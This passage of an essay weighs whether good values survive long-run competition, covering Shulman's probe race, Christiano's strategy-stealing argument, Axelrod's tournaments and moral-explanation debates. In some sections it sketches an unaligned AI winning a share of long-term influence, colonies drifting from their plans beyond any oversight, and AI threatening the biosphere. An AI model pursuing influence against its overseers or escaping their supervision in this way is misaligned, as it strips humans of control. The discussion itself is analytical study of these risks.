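The probe's fuel, engines, shielding and factory might also weigh far more than its data store. If they weighed a thousand times as much, a billionth more data would add about a trillionth to the total weight. Shulman takes a trillionth as a plausible loss of speed. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts. Near the speed of light, they would arrive less than four days late. Uneven gaps between stars, meteorite strikes and nearby supernovae would probably delay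 both sides much longer.

Whether such a small lag matters depends on how far apart the two civilisations start. If they start ten light-years apart, travel in straight lines and keep whatever they reach first, each would get most of the galaxies on its own side of the sky. A lag of a hundredth of a light-year would then lose the Eudaimonians only about one in a thousand of their most distant galaxies. But if the speed penalty were a billionth instead of a trillionth, they would be ten light-years behind by the end and would lose almost every galaxy at that distance. Chance delays much longer than the lag, or a greater distance between the starting points, would make the result more even. Shulman's conclusion requires at least one of these, or a penalty as small as he thinks.

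He also considered the resources the two sides might burn for extra speed. The Eudaimonians would burn resources too at first, as long as they gained more than they used up. As the universe filled, there would be less left to gain, so they would stop and leave the last places they settled intact.

### The limits on selection

If there were unclaimed stars at every distance, even a penalty of one trillionth would eventually ruin the Eudaimonians. After a trillion trillion light-years, they would be a trillion light-years behind. The Locusts would have surrounded them long before that and taken virtually everything outside a region perhaps billions of light-years across.

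But space is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding faster than nearby ones. According to *A Map of the Universe*, no signal or rocket sent today could ever reach a galaxy with a redshift (the stretching of its light by that expansion) above 1.69, which corresponds to a current distance of more than about 15 billion light-years. The race therefore covers a limited distance, which limits the lead that a very small difference in speed can produce.

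This limit exists because the expansion is speeding up, and physicists are less sure than they were in 2012 that this will continue. They attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which many had assumed to be constant. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) describes evidence from a large galaxy survey, at more than three standard deviations, that dark energy is changing. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that it is decaying, and one model they tested favours a future in which the universe may eventually collapse. A collapse would also end the race. But if the expansion slowed and never reversed, the race might have no end, and a small advantage in speed could decide the outcome after all.

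Selection also needs variation. If every probe passes on its instructions exactly, competition can change the proportions of the values that were there at the start, but it cannot create new ones. Animals copy their genes with errors in every generation, but engineers can store several copies of a file and compare them. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong. If a machine keeps three independent copies and uses the majority value, the chance that the bit comes out wrong is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred thousand trillion.

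Writers on space exploration disagree about whether engineers would take this much care. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) estimates that covering our galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, and argues that computers already copy data far more often than that with negligible error. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds a second safeguard, a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how many times human cells can divide.

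*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues the opposite. Careful copying takes time, and engineers who want results within their lifetimes would accept errors that build up until the probes break down. That may be true of such engineers, but it applies less to a civilisation that launched its probes for what they will do ten billion years later.

Exact copying matters even more because nobody in the home galaxy could supervise the probes. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that if colonists travelled at nearly the speed of light, colonies in seven-eighths of the volume they eventually settled could never send a message back to their home galaxy. If one of those colonies dropped its plans for happy people and simply kept spreading, nobody at home would ever know.

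In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano argues that history has not looked like this partly because people can extend their influence into the future only through children and successors, who are very imperfect copies of them. A foundation has to keep hiring staff, so its values gradually move back towards those of the people available to hire. He also thinks animals and most organisations are bad at expanding as a means to something else, so those that want growth for its own sake have tended to grow fastest. If people could build systems that plan far ahead and keep their aims, he expects selection to stop favouring selfishness and start favouring patience, as it does in Mitra and Sorger's model of an economy of savers.

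Wei Dai replied that such systems might come too late, after competition had already changed our values, or might be too inefficient to survive against messier designs. Christiano accepted that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought the chance that people would handle it well was above 50% but below 90%.

### Replies to Shulman

Shulman was responding to Hanson's work on races between colonists, and Hanson largely agreed with him in a comment. He wrote that whoever controls a large part of the frontier at the start can control a large part of what remains unburned at the end. But they would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and could use an oasis only once it had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He said this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program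 self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

Another commenter accepted that chance might swamp a very small speed penalty but thought Shulman was assuming too much, because a mutation could produce probes that no longer pursued happiness and did better at the frontier. Error correction makes such mutations less likely, but they threaten the Eudaimonians more than the Locusts. If a Locust probe stops trying to spread, others overtake it and the error disappears from the frontier. A Eudaimonian probe that loses its instructions about happiness travels just as fast, so competition doesn't remove it and the Eudaimonians have to prevent such errors by design.

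The same commenter doubted that colonists could easily defend what they had settled. If they could not, they might have to put all their resources into weapons and have nothing left for happy lives. Shulman's argument here depends on defence dominance, meaning that holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them. He replied that distances between stars are very large. He thought the need for defence might rule out very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years, when lower temperatures would allow more computing. But colonists could still use their resources quickly, before anyone arrived to take them.

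The commenter also asked who would pay for probes whose cargo brought their builders no personal benefit. Shulman thought a mission to spread for its own sake would attract even less support. A project that promised protection, scientific information or another valued result would find backers more easily.

### Why the starting shares matter

In the earlier example of two groups with a 1% difference in growth, the faster group would take over from almost any starting share. But if each side can copy the other's methods, neither keeps a growth advantage, and a 60–40 division stays the same however long the contest lasts. An inheritance, an election or a war that changes the division early on could therefore matter billions of years later. In Shulman's race, the instructions about happiness put the Eudaimonians at almost no disadvantage. But if they started with a tenth of the frontier instead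 of half, they could expect to end up with a fifth as much.

People can also lose their share through carelessness. In the discussion of his 2019 essay, Christiano worried that some might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If they merely dropped out of the contest, everyone else would gain in proportion. Handing their resources over would instead give the AI's aims more influence, and copying would then help preserve that gain.

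The amount of good a group can do with a given share of power depends on what makes a future valuable. Shulman thought that splitting the universe evenly could be half as good as giving the Eudaimonians all of it, which assumes that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Christiano makes the same assumption in his 2013 essay, and suspects that altruists would be responsible for most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. He thinks self-interested people would have little reason to create large populations or to ensure that future minds enjoyed their lives.

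None of this shows that the people with power will want anything good. A civilisation that wanted to fill the stars with suffering could use the same probes as the Eudaimonians, with different instructions and the same tiny penalty, and a cruel majority could use Taylor's argument to keep its share. Wei Dai noted that people, including himself, used "strategy-stealing assumption" for two different claims. One is that humans can gain about as much influence as their rivals. The other is that the result would be acceptable, which also depends on what humans want and how the universe works.

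Christiano's optimism about human values comes from a separate and more tentative argument. He thinks most people's wishes for the very distant future are fairly generous, and guesses that a future shaped by a mixture of those wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits he bases this mostly on academics and intellectuals. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of his 2013 essay, argues that people with our values might fail to make the future go well even if they had more than their share of influence.

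If Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is right that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value possible, the holders of power have a difficult target. They could still reach it if they aimed for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a working aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers wanted to fly. But people can become powerful without wanting a good future.

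## The view that goodness has power of its own

People who want a good future would have better odds if being good helped them gain power. It might, mainly because good people find partners more easily, cruel institutions provoke resistance, and people who care about future generations tend to save for them. All of this could be true even if intelligence brings no moral insight.

### Why cooperation pays

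In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, as with the two fleets that race for the same stars. Two selfish players who meet once will therefore probably finish with 1 point each.

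Players who expect to meet again have to consider how each move will affect later rounds. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each of the fourteen entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random, and the highest total score won. Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, the shortest program, came first. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged about 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that unbroken cooperation would have earned. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that never defect first, and none of the others were.

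Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. Matches now ended at random, so no program could plan a safe betrayal for the final round. The entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won the first tournament, but Rapoport submitted it again and it won again. Nice programs took fourteen of the top fifteen places and only one of the bottom fifteen.

Tit for Tat can't outscore its opponent in a single match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It won overall because it did fairly well with nearly every program, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other. Axelrod also ran a simulation in which programs multiplied in proportion to their scores. The one program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice spread at first by exploiting weak entries, then died out once those entries were gone.

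Cooperation scores better than defection here only if the players are likely to meet again. Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Against Tit for Tat, a player who always cooperates can expect a total of 3/(1 − w) points, and one who always defects can expect 5 + w/(1 − w). If w is 0.9, that is 30 points for cooperating and 14 for defecting. If w is 0.3, it is about 4.3 for cooperating and 5.4 for defecting.

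Even in a long game, a ruthless player can sometimes outscore its opponent. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player can fix the relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. An extortionate player can ensure, for example, that its average gain above 1 point a round is three times its opponent's. One way is to cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only it cooperated and 7/26 after only the opponent cooperated, and always to defect after both defected. The opponent then does best by cooperating every time, which gives the extortioner about 3.73 points a round and the opponent 1.91. Retaliating lowers the opponent's own score too.

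Extortioners do badly against each other because each one's gain above 1 point a round must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both earn exactly 1 point. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2013) studied populations in which players copy strategies that earn more than their own, and found that generous strategies did best unless the population was very small. A generous player bears more of the loss when it and its opponent fall short of full cooperation, but two generous players earn 3 points a round each.

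The exception for small populations matters here because a contest between a handful of states or civilisations may be closer to that case. If there are only two players, one can get ahead just by making the other worse off, but harming one rival helps very little when there are hundreds. In a 2014 paper, Stewart and Plotkin also found that cooperation often collapsed when the payoffs could evolve along with the strategies.

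All these players can hurt each other equally. If one player could only cooperate, the other would earn 5 points a round by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and would have no selfish reason to cooperate however long the game lasted. In 1751 David Hume described a similar case, in which rational creatures lived among us but were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, because justice exists because it is useful, and we would gain nothing by treating them justly.

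People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and as Forethought points out in *Convergence and Compromise*, chickens can't organise or go on strike. Engineers might one day design digital minds that never complain about how people use them.

Kindness to the weak can improve a person's reputation among the strong. Someone who cheats a child, for example, may lose the trust of every adult who hears about it. But people can have a reputation for honesty without being honest. Leiter (2001) observes in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations* that Americans trusted their leaders during the Persian Gulf War despite Vietnam and Watergate.

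Markets are a more hopeful example. Adam Smith wrote that we get our dinner because the butcher and the baker pursue their own interest, and trade among mostly selfish people has made humanity far richer. Forethought asks whether self-interest could produce a very good future in the same way, and doubts it, partly because people might create digital servants with bad lives if they benefited from the work. Customers can take their money to another butcher, but a digital servant, much like a farm animal, may have no money and nowhere else to go.

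### Why injustice may be unstable

Enslaved people had little money and few weapons, yet governments almost everywhere have abolished slavery. Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, argues that slavery's injustice is part of the reason. (The title comes from Martin Luther King's line that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends towards justice.)

Slaves, like everyone else, had interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity. Slavery was unjust because of how it violated those interests. These violations led slaves to resist, at considerable cost to their owners, and led other people to oppose slavery on moral grounds. Both kinds of opposition weakened slavery. In a passage that Leiter quotes, Cohen insists that he means "the consequences of slavery's injustice", not just the consequences of people thinking it wrong.

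The philosopher Peter Railton had proposed a more general mechanism in 1986. When a society ignores the interests of some group, the group's members come to see what they have in common and press together for change. Atheist Ethicist (2016), a philosophy blog, compares the resulting unrest to an upset stomach, a sign that the society is doing something bad for itself. Railton defines what is morally best as what is rational from the point of view of society as a whole, so on his account such unrest is a response to moral error. Leiter objects that followers of Kant, among others, would reject this definition.

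Cohen first drafted his essay for a 1986 symposium on moral realism, when philosophers were arguing about whether moral facts explain anything. Gilbert Harman had argued in 1977 that they don't. He compared moral judgements with scientific observations. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone past, the best explanation of what she saw includes a proton. But if someone sees children set fire to a cat and thinks it wrong, Harman believed that the onlooker's psychology completely explains the judgement and that the wrongness of the act explains nothing.

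Nicholas Sturgeon replied with a test, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out. If a fact is irrelevant to an event, the event would have happened without it. By this test, when an onlooker condemns children for tormenting a cat, the wrongness of what they did is relevant to the condemnation. If the children had done nothing wrong, they would not have been tormenting the cat, and the onlooker would probably not have condemned them. Likewise, if slavery had been less bad, opposition to it would have grown more slowly.

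Sturgeon thought this might solve a historical puzzle, in a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022). Slavery was very old and existed throughout the New World, but strong and widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and English- and French-speaking North America. One explanation, which he knew was controversial, is that slavery in the British and French colonies was worse than earlier slavery or slavery in Latin America.

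Harman could ask instead whether the onlooker would still have condemned the children if they had acted exactly as they did and it had somehow not been wrong. Sturgeon accepted that the onlooker might well have done so, but pointed out that a physicist whose theories were completely mistaken would also "see" a proton that wasn't there. On this reading, the test counts against physics as much as ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) adds that many people cannot consistently agree with Harman, because anyone who thinks her moral beliefs are justified because she is sensitive to the moral truth must also think that the truth partly explains why she holds them.

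That still leaves the possibility that the onlooker was reacting to the cat's pain, and that the pain explains everything.

### Injustice or interests?

Cohen faces the same difficulty. Slaves ran away and rebelled because slavery denied them things they badly wanted, and it is hard to see what the word "injustice" adds to that explanation. Leiter thinks the slaves' interests are enough to explain their resistance, and that we can define interests without any moral content, as what people would want under suitable conditions.

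He also looks at how historians explain the end of racial segregation in the United States. They cite black migration to the North, which created congressional districts where black voters had real power, and the anger of black veterans whom segregation kept from the benefits of the GI Bill. Above all they cite the Cold War, because segregation made it harder for the American government to win over Africa and Asia. The injustice of segregation is not among these factors, though a defender of Cohen might say it helped cause the veterans' anger.

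There is a good argument for keeping the moral term. Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, compares it to temperature. If a glass container cracks at 100°C, a physicist could list the molecules that struck the glass, but the list wouldn't show, as the temperature does, that other molecules at the same temperature would have cracked it too. David Brink had made a similar point about South Africa under apartheid. A list of its laws wouldn't show that somewhat different laws, if they were unjust in the same way, would also have led to protest. Sinclair accepts that such explanations can be good but denies that moral realism follows.

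But Brink's example referred to "racial oppression", and Sinclair changed this to "injustice" to fit his own discussion. A phrase like "laws that frustrate the basic interests of most of the population" would cover the same range of cases, so the comparison with temperature gives no reason to prefer "injustice" to "interests".

It is better to compare the two explanations in cases where they predict different things. Abolition was just, but it threatened the interests of slaveholders, and in the American South they went to war to keep their slaves. Factory farming may be the opposite case, an unjust arrangement that meets no resistance from those it harms. If it is a great injustice, as many people believe, chickens have still done nothing to undermine it. In both cases we can predict resistance from whose interests suffer and how much power they have, and knowing whether the arrangement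 is just doesn't improve the prediction.

The moral term may be more useful in explaining the actions of people who had nothing to gain. Thousands of English families, for example, gave up sugar in the 1790s because slaves had grown it. Cohen thinks slavery's injustice partly explains convictions like theirs. He could add that slaveholders had to justify slavery to outsiders with reasons that no slave could have accepted, and that such reasons are hard to defend in open argument. Leiter replies that "partly" is too weak, because the injustice would have to be part of the best explanation of those convictions. He thinks evolution and early childhood explain moral judgements better.

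Much of Cohen's argument holds even if Leiter is right. Rulers who respect people's interests would still face less resistance and could spend less on guards, whether or not injustice is anything more than the harm to those interests. But these advantages give rulers no reason to respect the interests of people who can neither resist nor attract sympathy.

Blake (2012), reviewing *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, doubts that the effect is strong even for people who can resist. He thinks people are so good at explaining injustice away that knowing an institution is unjust may tell us almost nothing about how long it will last. For example, he considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, yet many poorer Americans vote to preserve it. He also warns that an institution can end in name only. After federal troops left the South, much of what had made slavery repugnant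 came back under Jim Crow, the laws that segregated black Americans.

*Moral Explanations* treats King's claim that societies tend towards justice as separate from the claim that injustice helped to end slavery. King's claim could be true even if the effect of injustice were weak. Suppose unjust institutions have a 0.2% chance of ending each year, and just ones have a 0.1% chance of giving way to unjust ones. In the long run, a society would spend about two-thirds of its time under just institutions, wherever it started. But if some regime could prevent all resistance, perhaps by building workers who wanted only to serve, the chance of unjust institutions ending would fall to zero. Such a society would sooner or later become unjust and stay that way.

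### Why patience may favour altruists

Wanting to help people in the distant future gives altruists a reason to save that people who care only about their own lifetimes don't have. Suppose altruists own 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest all their returns, so their wealth grows at 5% a year. Everyone else spends part of their returns, and their wealth grows at 3%. After t years, the altruists have (1/99) × (1.05/1.03)^t times as much as everyone else. The two groups have equal wealth when t = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.03), or after about 240 years. After another 240 years, the altruists own 99% of the total.

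In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano extends the argument to families and politics. People who care more about the future may have more children to influence it. They may also use their political influence to shape government a century from now, while others use theirs to win current political contests.

A loss of 2% a year to taxes, theft or trustees with different aims would cancel the altruists' advantage, just as small losses would for groups that grow through their children. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, for the cities to lend to young tradesmen and hold for two hundred years. Under the same instructions, the Boston fund had grown to about $5 million by 1990 and the Philadelphia fund to about $2 million. The altruists' returns would also fall as they came to own more of the economy, as happens to the patient households in Mitra and Sorger's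 model, so 240 years would be an underestimate.

In the Forethought essay, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that free choices about saving and children might favour altruists in the long run. Their main reply is that patience can serve any aim, a miser's as well as a philanthropist's, and that the followers of an ideology can be extremely patient and completely misguided. They also suggest that it may be right to care less about the future, in which case selection would favour a moral mistake.

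They also point out that the altruists could run out of time. In the example above, the altruists would still own only about 6% of the wealth after a century. If lock-in came before then, the wealth they would have had by 2300 wouldn't matter.

### Evolution as progress towards the good

Some good things may become common just because they are useful. Whatever people want in the future, they will probably need knowledge and feats of engineering to get it, and perhaps some of these are good in themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could make the future very good in absolute terms, but still well short of what it could be. In their comparison, someone who loves owning books will end up with far more of them than someone who buys them only to be well read.

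Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, went much further and identified evolution with progress towards the good. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that matter has an inner side as well as an outer one, and that consciousness increases as matter becomes more complex, from molecules to cells to animals with brains. In his account, human thought then formed a layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. He expected the minds in it to draw together through love until they reached a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with God. He believed individuals would become more fully themselves in this unity rather than dissolve into it.

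If Teilhard was right, goodness cannot lose in the long run. He considered whether a disaster, such as a collision with another body in space, might end humanity first, but dismissed the idea because he thought humanity was irreplaceable and so had to reach the goal.

This assumes what he needed to prove. Fossil evidence that brains grew larger in some lineages can't show that evolution has a goal, let alone a good one. In the comments on *Why might the future be good?*, one reader similarly claimed that evolution leads to more goodness over time. Another replied that it is a "pretty big jump" from saying that evolution has a direction to saying that it is the direction we want, and cited experiments on group selection. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles by repeatedly founding new colonies from the colonies with the fewest adults. The colonies got smaller, partly because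 the beetles ate more of each other's eggs and young. An optimist might have expected them to evolve restraint and lay fewer eggs instead.

Defining good as whatever evolution tends towards would not help Teilhard, for the reason Bostrom gave with his example of the plague. Teilhard clearly meant more than that when he wrote about love, so he needed evidence that evolution favours love over the long run, but his fossil evidence was mostly about brains.

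## What good values cost in a contest

Good people may attract allies, but their values can also stop them from doing things that would help them win. Copying a rival's strategy works best for values that concern only what happens after the contest. But most people also care about how they compete, who gets hurt and how their families live in the meantime, and they can't put all of that off until they have won.

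### Spending on the present

Caring about the present reduces people's influence over the distant future. In an example from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, an unaligned AI owns 1% of all resources and spends everything on influencing the distant future. People own the other 99% but spend only a tenth of it that way, because they also want to live well now. The AI therefore spends 1 unit for every 9.9 that people spend, and ends up with 1/10.9, or about 9%, of the influence.

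The people in this example lose fairly little, since their share falls from 99% to 91%. But if each side started with half the resources, the same habits would leave the people with about 9%.

Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage, because afterwards both sides can manage their savings equally well. That holds only if people leave their savings alone. If the next generation spent nine-tenths of those savings on itself, the AI's share would rise to about 50%, and to 91% if a third generation did the same. People could prevent this by putting the money in trust early, though trustees have their own failings.

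Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value, if people would on reflection wish they had given the long term more weight. The objection is fair, but the nine-tenths isn't all waste, because it pays for food, medicine and schools. Anyone who thinks present lives matter should accept some loss of future influence to provide these things.

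### Scruples

Someone who wants there to be fewer lies might tell one to defeat a habitual liar, but someone who follows a rule against lying won't, even if her refusal leads to more lies. Philosophers call rules like this deontological constraints. Carlsmith lists them among the reasons strategy-stealing could fail, since a paperclip maximiser would lie, cheat and steal whenever it helped.

How much people lose by being honest depends on how often liars get caught. Suppose a successful lie brings in 1 extra unit and a liar who is caught loses a business partner worth 10. If the chance of being caught is p, the average gain from lying is (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, so lying is profitable only when p is below about 9%. Traders who deal with each other every week will usually do better by telling the truth. A general who fakes a surrender to win the last battle of a war may never again face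 the people he deceived. Honest people are therefore most disadvantaged in contests that a single move can decide.

Giving up a moral rule to compete does not always leave someone better off by their own values. Imagine a factory owner who could raise output from 100 units to 110 by using workers who suffer. If she thinks the suffering cancels a fifth of the value of what they make, the 110 units are worth only 88 to her, so she would do better to keep her rule and lose a little ground to a ruthless rival who uses such workers. But if he reinvests the extra 10% every year, she will soon fall far behind. A law that bound them both would help, as would machines that did the same work without feeling anything.

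Liberal countries have done well without the worst forms of exploitation, which might suggest that scruples are only a small disadvantage. Carlsmith is wary of this evidence because it covers only about a hundred years and very few of the political strategies someone might one day try.

### Fragile people and reckless rivals

People depend on the biosphere for breathable air. An AI that could survive without a biosphere could threaten ours, so anyone who cares about biological humans has to defend it as well.

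Feeding and housing those humans would take almost none of a large civilisation's resources. Everyone on Earth uses about 20 trillion watts in total, while the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, so a civilisation that captured all of that could support today's population on about one part in twenty trillion of it. People are most vulnerable early on, while they share a planet with their rivals and one attack could reach everybody. Shelters and settlements away from Earth would reduce the danger, as would uploading for those who believe an upload would still be them.

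Caution is another disadvantage that rivals can avoid. Carlsmith points out that unreflective agents may gain an advantage even when they are mistaken by their own standards. For example, someone who never checks whether her plan will cause suffering saves time, even though the answer might have horrified her.

Whether recklessness is an advantage over many rounds depends on who suffers when it goes wrong. If reckless groups have a 10% chance of destroying themselves in each round, only about 12% of them will survive twenty rounds, and cautious groups can take over what the others leave behind. But if one reckless group is enough to destroy everybody, selection cannot favour the cautious, because they die too.

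A small group also has less reason to help prevent a shared catastrophe. As one commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out, a group that does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction still benefits from other people's efforts. If a majority with 99% of the resources spent a tenth of them on safety and the remaining 1% spent nothing, the minority's share would grow only to about 1.1%. If two powers were equal and only one spent a tenth of its resources on safety, its share would fall from 50% to about 47%, so it would have a stronger reason to insist that the other contribute too.

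### Threats, persuasion and drift

Taylor's symmetry argument concerns games with a fixed prize, which no player can threaten to destroy. Suppose a group with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy everything, and the majority thinks there is a 5% chance that the group would do it. A majority that expects to keep the other 99% would rather give up almost 5 percentage points than take that risk, so the group could raise its share to nearly 6%. It could then make the same threat again. A firm policy of never giving in would remove most people's reason to make threats, but it wouldn't deter anyone who wanted the destruction for its own sake.

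Several readers of Carlsmith's talk worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. One guessed there was about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could trigger it. If so, even a tiny group might be able to extort everyone else by threatening to trigger it, unless someone policed every settled region.

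Persuasion is a subtler danger, because people who are still working out what they want have to listen to arguments that a machine with a fixed goal can ignore. Shutting out all outside influence would protect people from manipulation but would also stop them learning, so good people will probably want something in between, perhaps with trusted assistants to check what they hear. Some values may also spread more easily than others, whatever their merits. This could favour good values, since people are easier to recruit to a cause that promises their children good lives than to one that aims only to make paperclips.

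Parents who want their children to share their values have to spend time teaching them, and a civilisation with artificial successors would have to put effort into checking them. Agents who don't care what their successors want can skip that work, but this helps whatever values the successors end up with, not the agents' own. If the successors come to want something else, they may win the contest without advancing their founder's aims.

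Good values may also be harder to pass on because they are difficult to measure. A company can check its profits every quarter, but a charity that wants people to flourish has a much harder time telling whether its staff are still pursuing that aim. The same problem arises in training an AI or holding an alliance together. Christiano's idea of flexible influence offers a way round this. The charity could ask its AI to gather money and other resources, which are easy to count, and decide later how to use them.

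In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai doubted that this would be enough. He argued that an AI that respects its owner's wishes will follow them even when they are mistaken, and that the owner may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant broad instructions, such as to acquire influence that the owner could use later, so the owner would not have to choose the strategy. Wei Dai answered that Christiano had earlier described such systems as following much narrower wishes, like scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that a vague idea of "short-term preferences" made the same AI seem safe in one argument and competitive in another. Christiano said he meant what people would want on reflection. That makes his position more consistent, but someone still has to build an AI that can work out what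 that is.

### Rivals who want only to grow

Most of these disadvantages would be smaller if good people started with a large majority or could make binding agreements with their rivals. Agreements would help much less against locusts, who want only to expand and consume.

Locusts gain nothing from a treaty to save stars, as in the earlier race between two fleets. Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a program that always defects, however generous the other player is. Arms treaties have the same problem, because locusts might enjoy building weapons.

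If the locusts cared only about how many of the 100 stars they burned, the other fleet could offer them a deal. If both fleets raced, the locusts would get 50 stars and the other fleet would keep 30. The other fleet could instead offer the locusts 60 and travel slowly enough to keep the remaining 40, which would leave both sides better off. But the locusts could reach 80 stars by breaking the agreement, so someone would have to enforce it. If they wanted to burn the stars as fast as possible, as Carlsmith's locusts do, they would have no reason to stop at 60. They would also reach the next region with more fuel than if both fleets had raced.

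How much locusts could gain by burning everything depends partly on how fast ships can already go. If burning a galaxy made a ship 1% faster, the ship would be about 10 million light-years ahead after travelling a billion light-years. A ship already moving at 99.9% of the speed of light can go at most about 0.1% faster, however much it burns. Locusts would also gain much less from their speed if other civilisations could hold on to what they had already settled.

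After the talk, someone pointed out that there are no full locusts today and that any future ones would probably start as half-locusts. Carlsmith replied that there would still be a gradient. A company or state that came to value power slightly more for its own sake might gain slightly more of it, and a further step might bring a further gain. His answer makes the danger more realistic, but it depends on every small step bringing an advantage. A state that became openly greedier might instead frighten its neighbours into an alliance against it.

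### Is concern for suffering a handicap?

Buhler argues that competition especially disadvantages people who want to prevent suffering. Two groups might compete for a planet or a much larger region of space, where both value pleasure but only one minds suffering. Expanding as fast as they can will cause some suffering, say x units for every 10 units of value they create. Buhler calls the ratio x/10 the "disvalue penalty". The group that minds suffering has a reason to slow down and look for safer methods, while the other group's penalty is zero and it can start at once. Buhler concludes that, other things being equal, the civilisations that control the most space will tend to care little about suffering.

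Shulman's reply, on behalf of the Eudaimonians, is that the caring group can expand first and deal with suffering later. Buhler accepts that some things can wait, such as working out how to create happy minds without making them suffer. But a civilisation has to think about how to avoid a terrible war with its neighbours before it meets them. If it plans its expansion using conscious simulations that suffer, it can't undo that suffering afterwards. The caring group also has more to fear from errors and sabotage, because a mind designed for pleasure may need only a small change to feel pain.

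People who care about suffering could try to join the faster group and make it more careful. Buhler expects this to fail because pushing for caution would slow the project down, so those who kept their places would be the ones who didn't push very hard.

How much a civilisation loses by stopping to think depends heavily on how far away its competitors are. Suppose it spends a thousand years on precautions and then expands at nearly the speed of light. A rival that set out at the same speed from ten light-years away, at the start of those thousand years, would reach every star first. A rival a billion light-years away would gain very little from the same head start, because the point where the two met would move only 500 light-years, about a millionth of the distance to it. So Buhler's argument is much stronger for groups on the same planet than for civilisations in distant galaxies.

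Postponement also works better for people who weigh suffering against other things. If x is 1, a group that counts pleasure and suffering equally still nets 9 units for every 10 it creates, so it has a good reason to expand quickly and accept some harm. A group that gives absolute priority to preventing suffering may have to avoid expanding. Buhler adds that people who currently worry about suffering also tend to doubt that colonising space is a good idea, and competition might remove both attitudes together.

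Buhler is deeply uncertain how strong this effect is. Unlike locusts, the faster group gets nothing it wants from suffering, so it might agree to precautions that demanded little of it in return for a small concession. More demanding precautions would be harder to negotiate, especially once the faster group had a lead.

One reader suggested that the most suffering-focused agents might win after all by triggering vacuum decay, which no rival could stop. This would give them enormous influence over the future, but it would destroy all happiness along with the suffering and make Christiano's flexible influence useless. Buhler replied that this possibility was new to him and that its importance depended on the physics.

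### When bad values are the handicap

A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that many of these handicaps could burden bad values instead. Carlsmith agreed, and admitted it was "a little cheat-sy" to choose a rival that lacked whatever burden he was discussing. Bad people can have taboos and fragile dependants too. A regime that let only one ethnic group become engineers would have fewer good engineers, and a tyrant who trusted nobody would have to spend heavily on guards. Strategy-stealing holds without exception only if no possible set of values has any advantage over ours, which Carlsmith thinks would be very surprising. But good values are at a disadvantage in practice only if rivals with such an advantage actually exist and have enough resources to matter.

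Competitiveness may not be a single scale. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Similarly, a ruthless group might beat an honest one in a short war and then lose to it over fifty years of trade.

Another questioner asked Carlsmith why he assumed competition would erode goodness when markets reward firms for giving people what they want. He answered that markets give people what they want in proportion to what they can pay. Unconscious agents that wanted staples could trade very efficiently with unconscious agents that wanted paperclips, and nothing in the market would correct for the fact that no one could enjoy the result.

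In a written reply to the talk, one reader suggested a distinction that may explain part of the disagreement: "values" can mean the habits by which a creature or a culture survives, or goals unrelated to its survival. Competition acts directly on kindness that is a habit of living together, and may strengthen it, while people who hold kindness as a goal for the distant future may be able to put off acting on it. Most people's kindness is a bit of both, so competition could preserve their fairness towards useful partners while weakening their concern for everyone else.

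### What spreads in AI training

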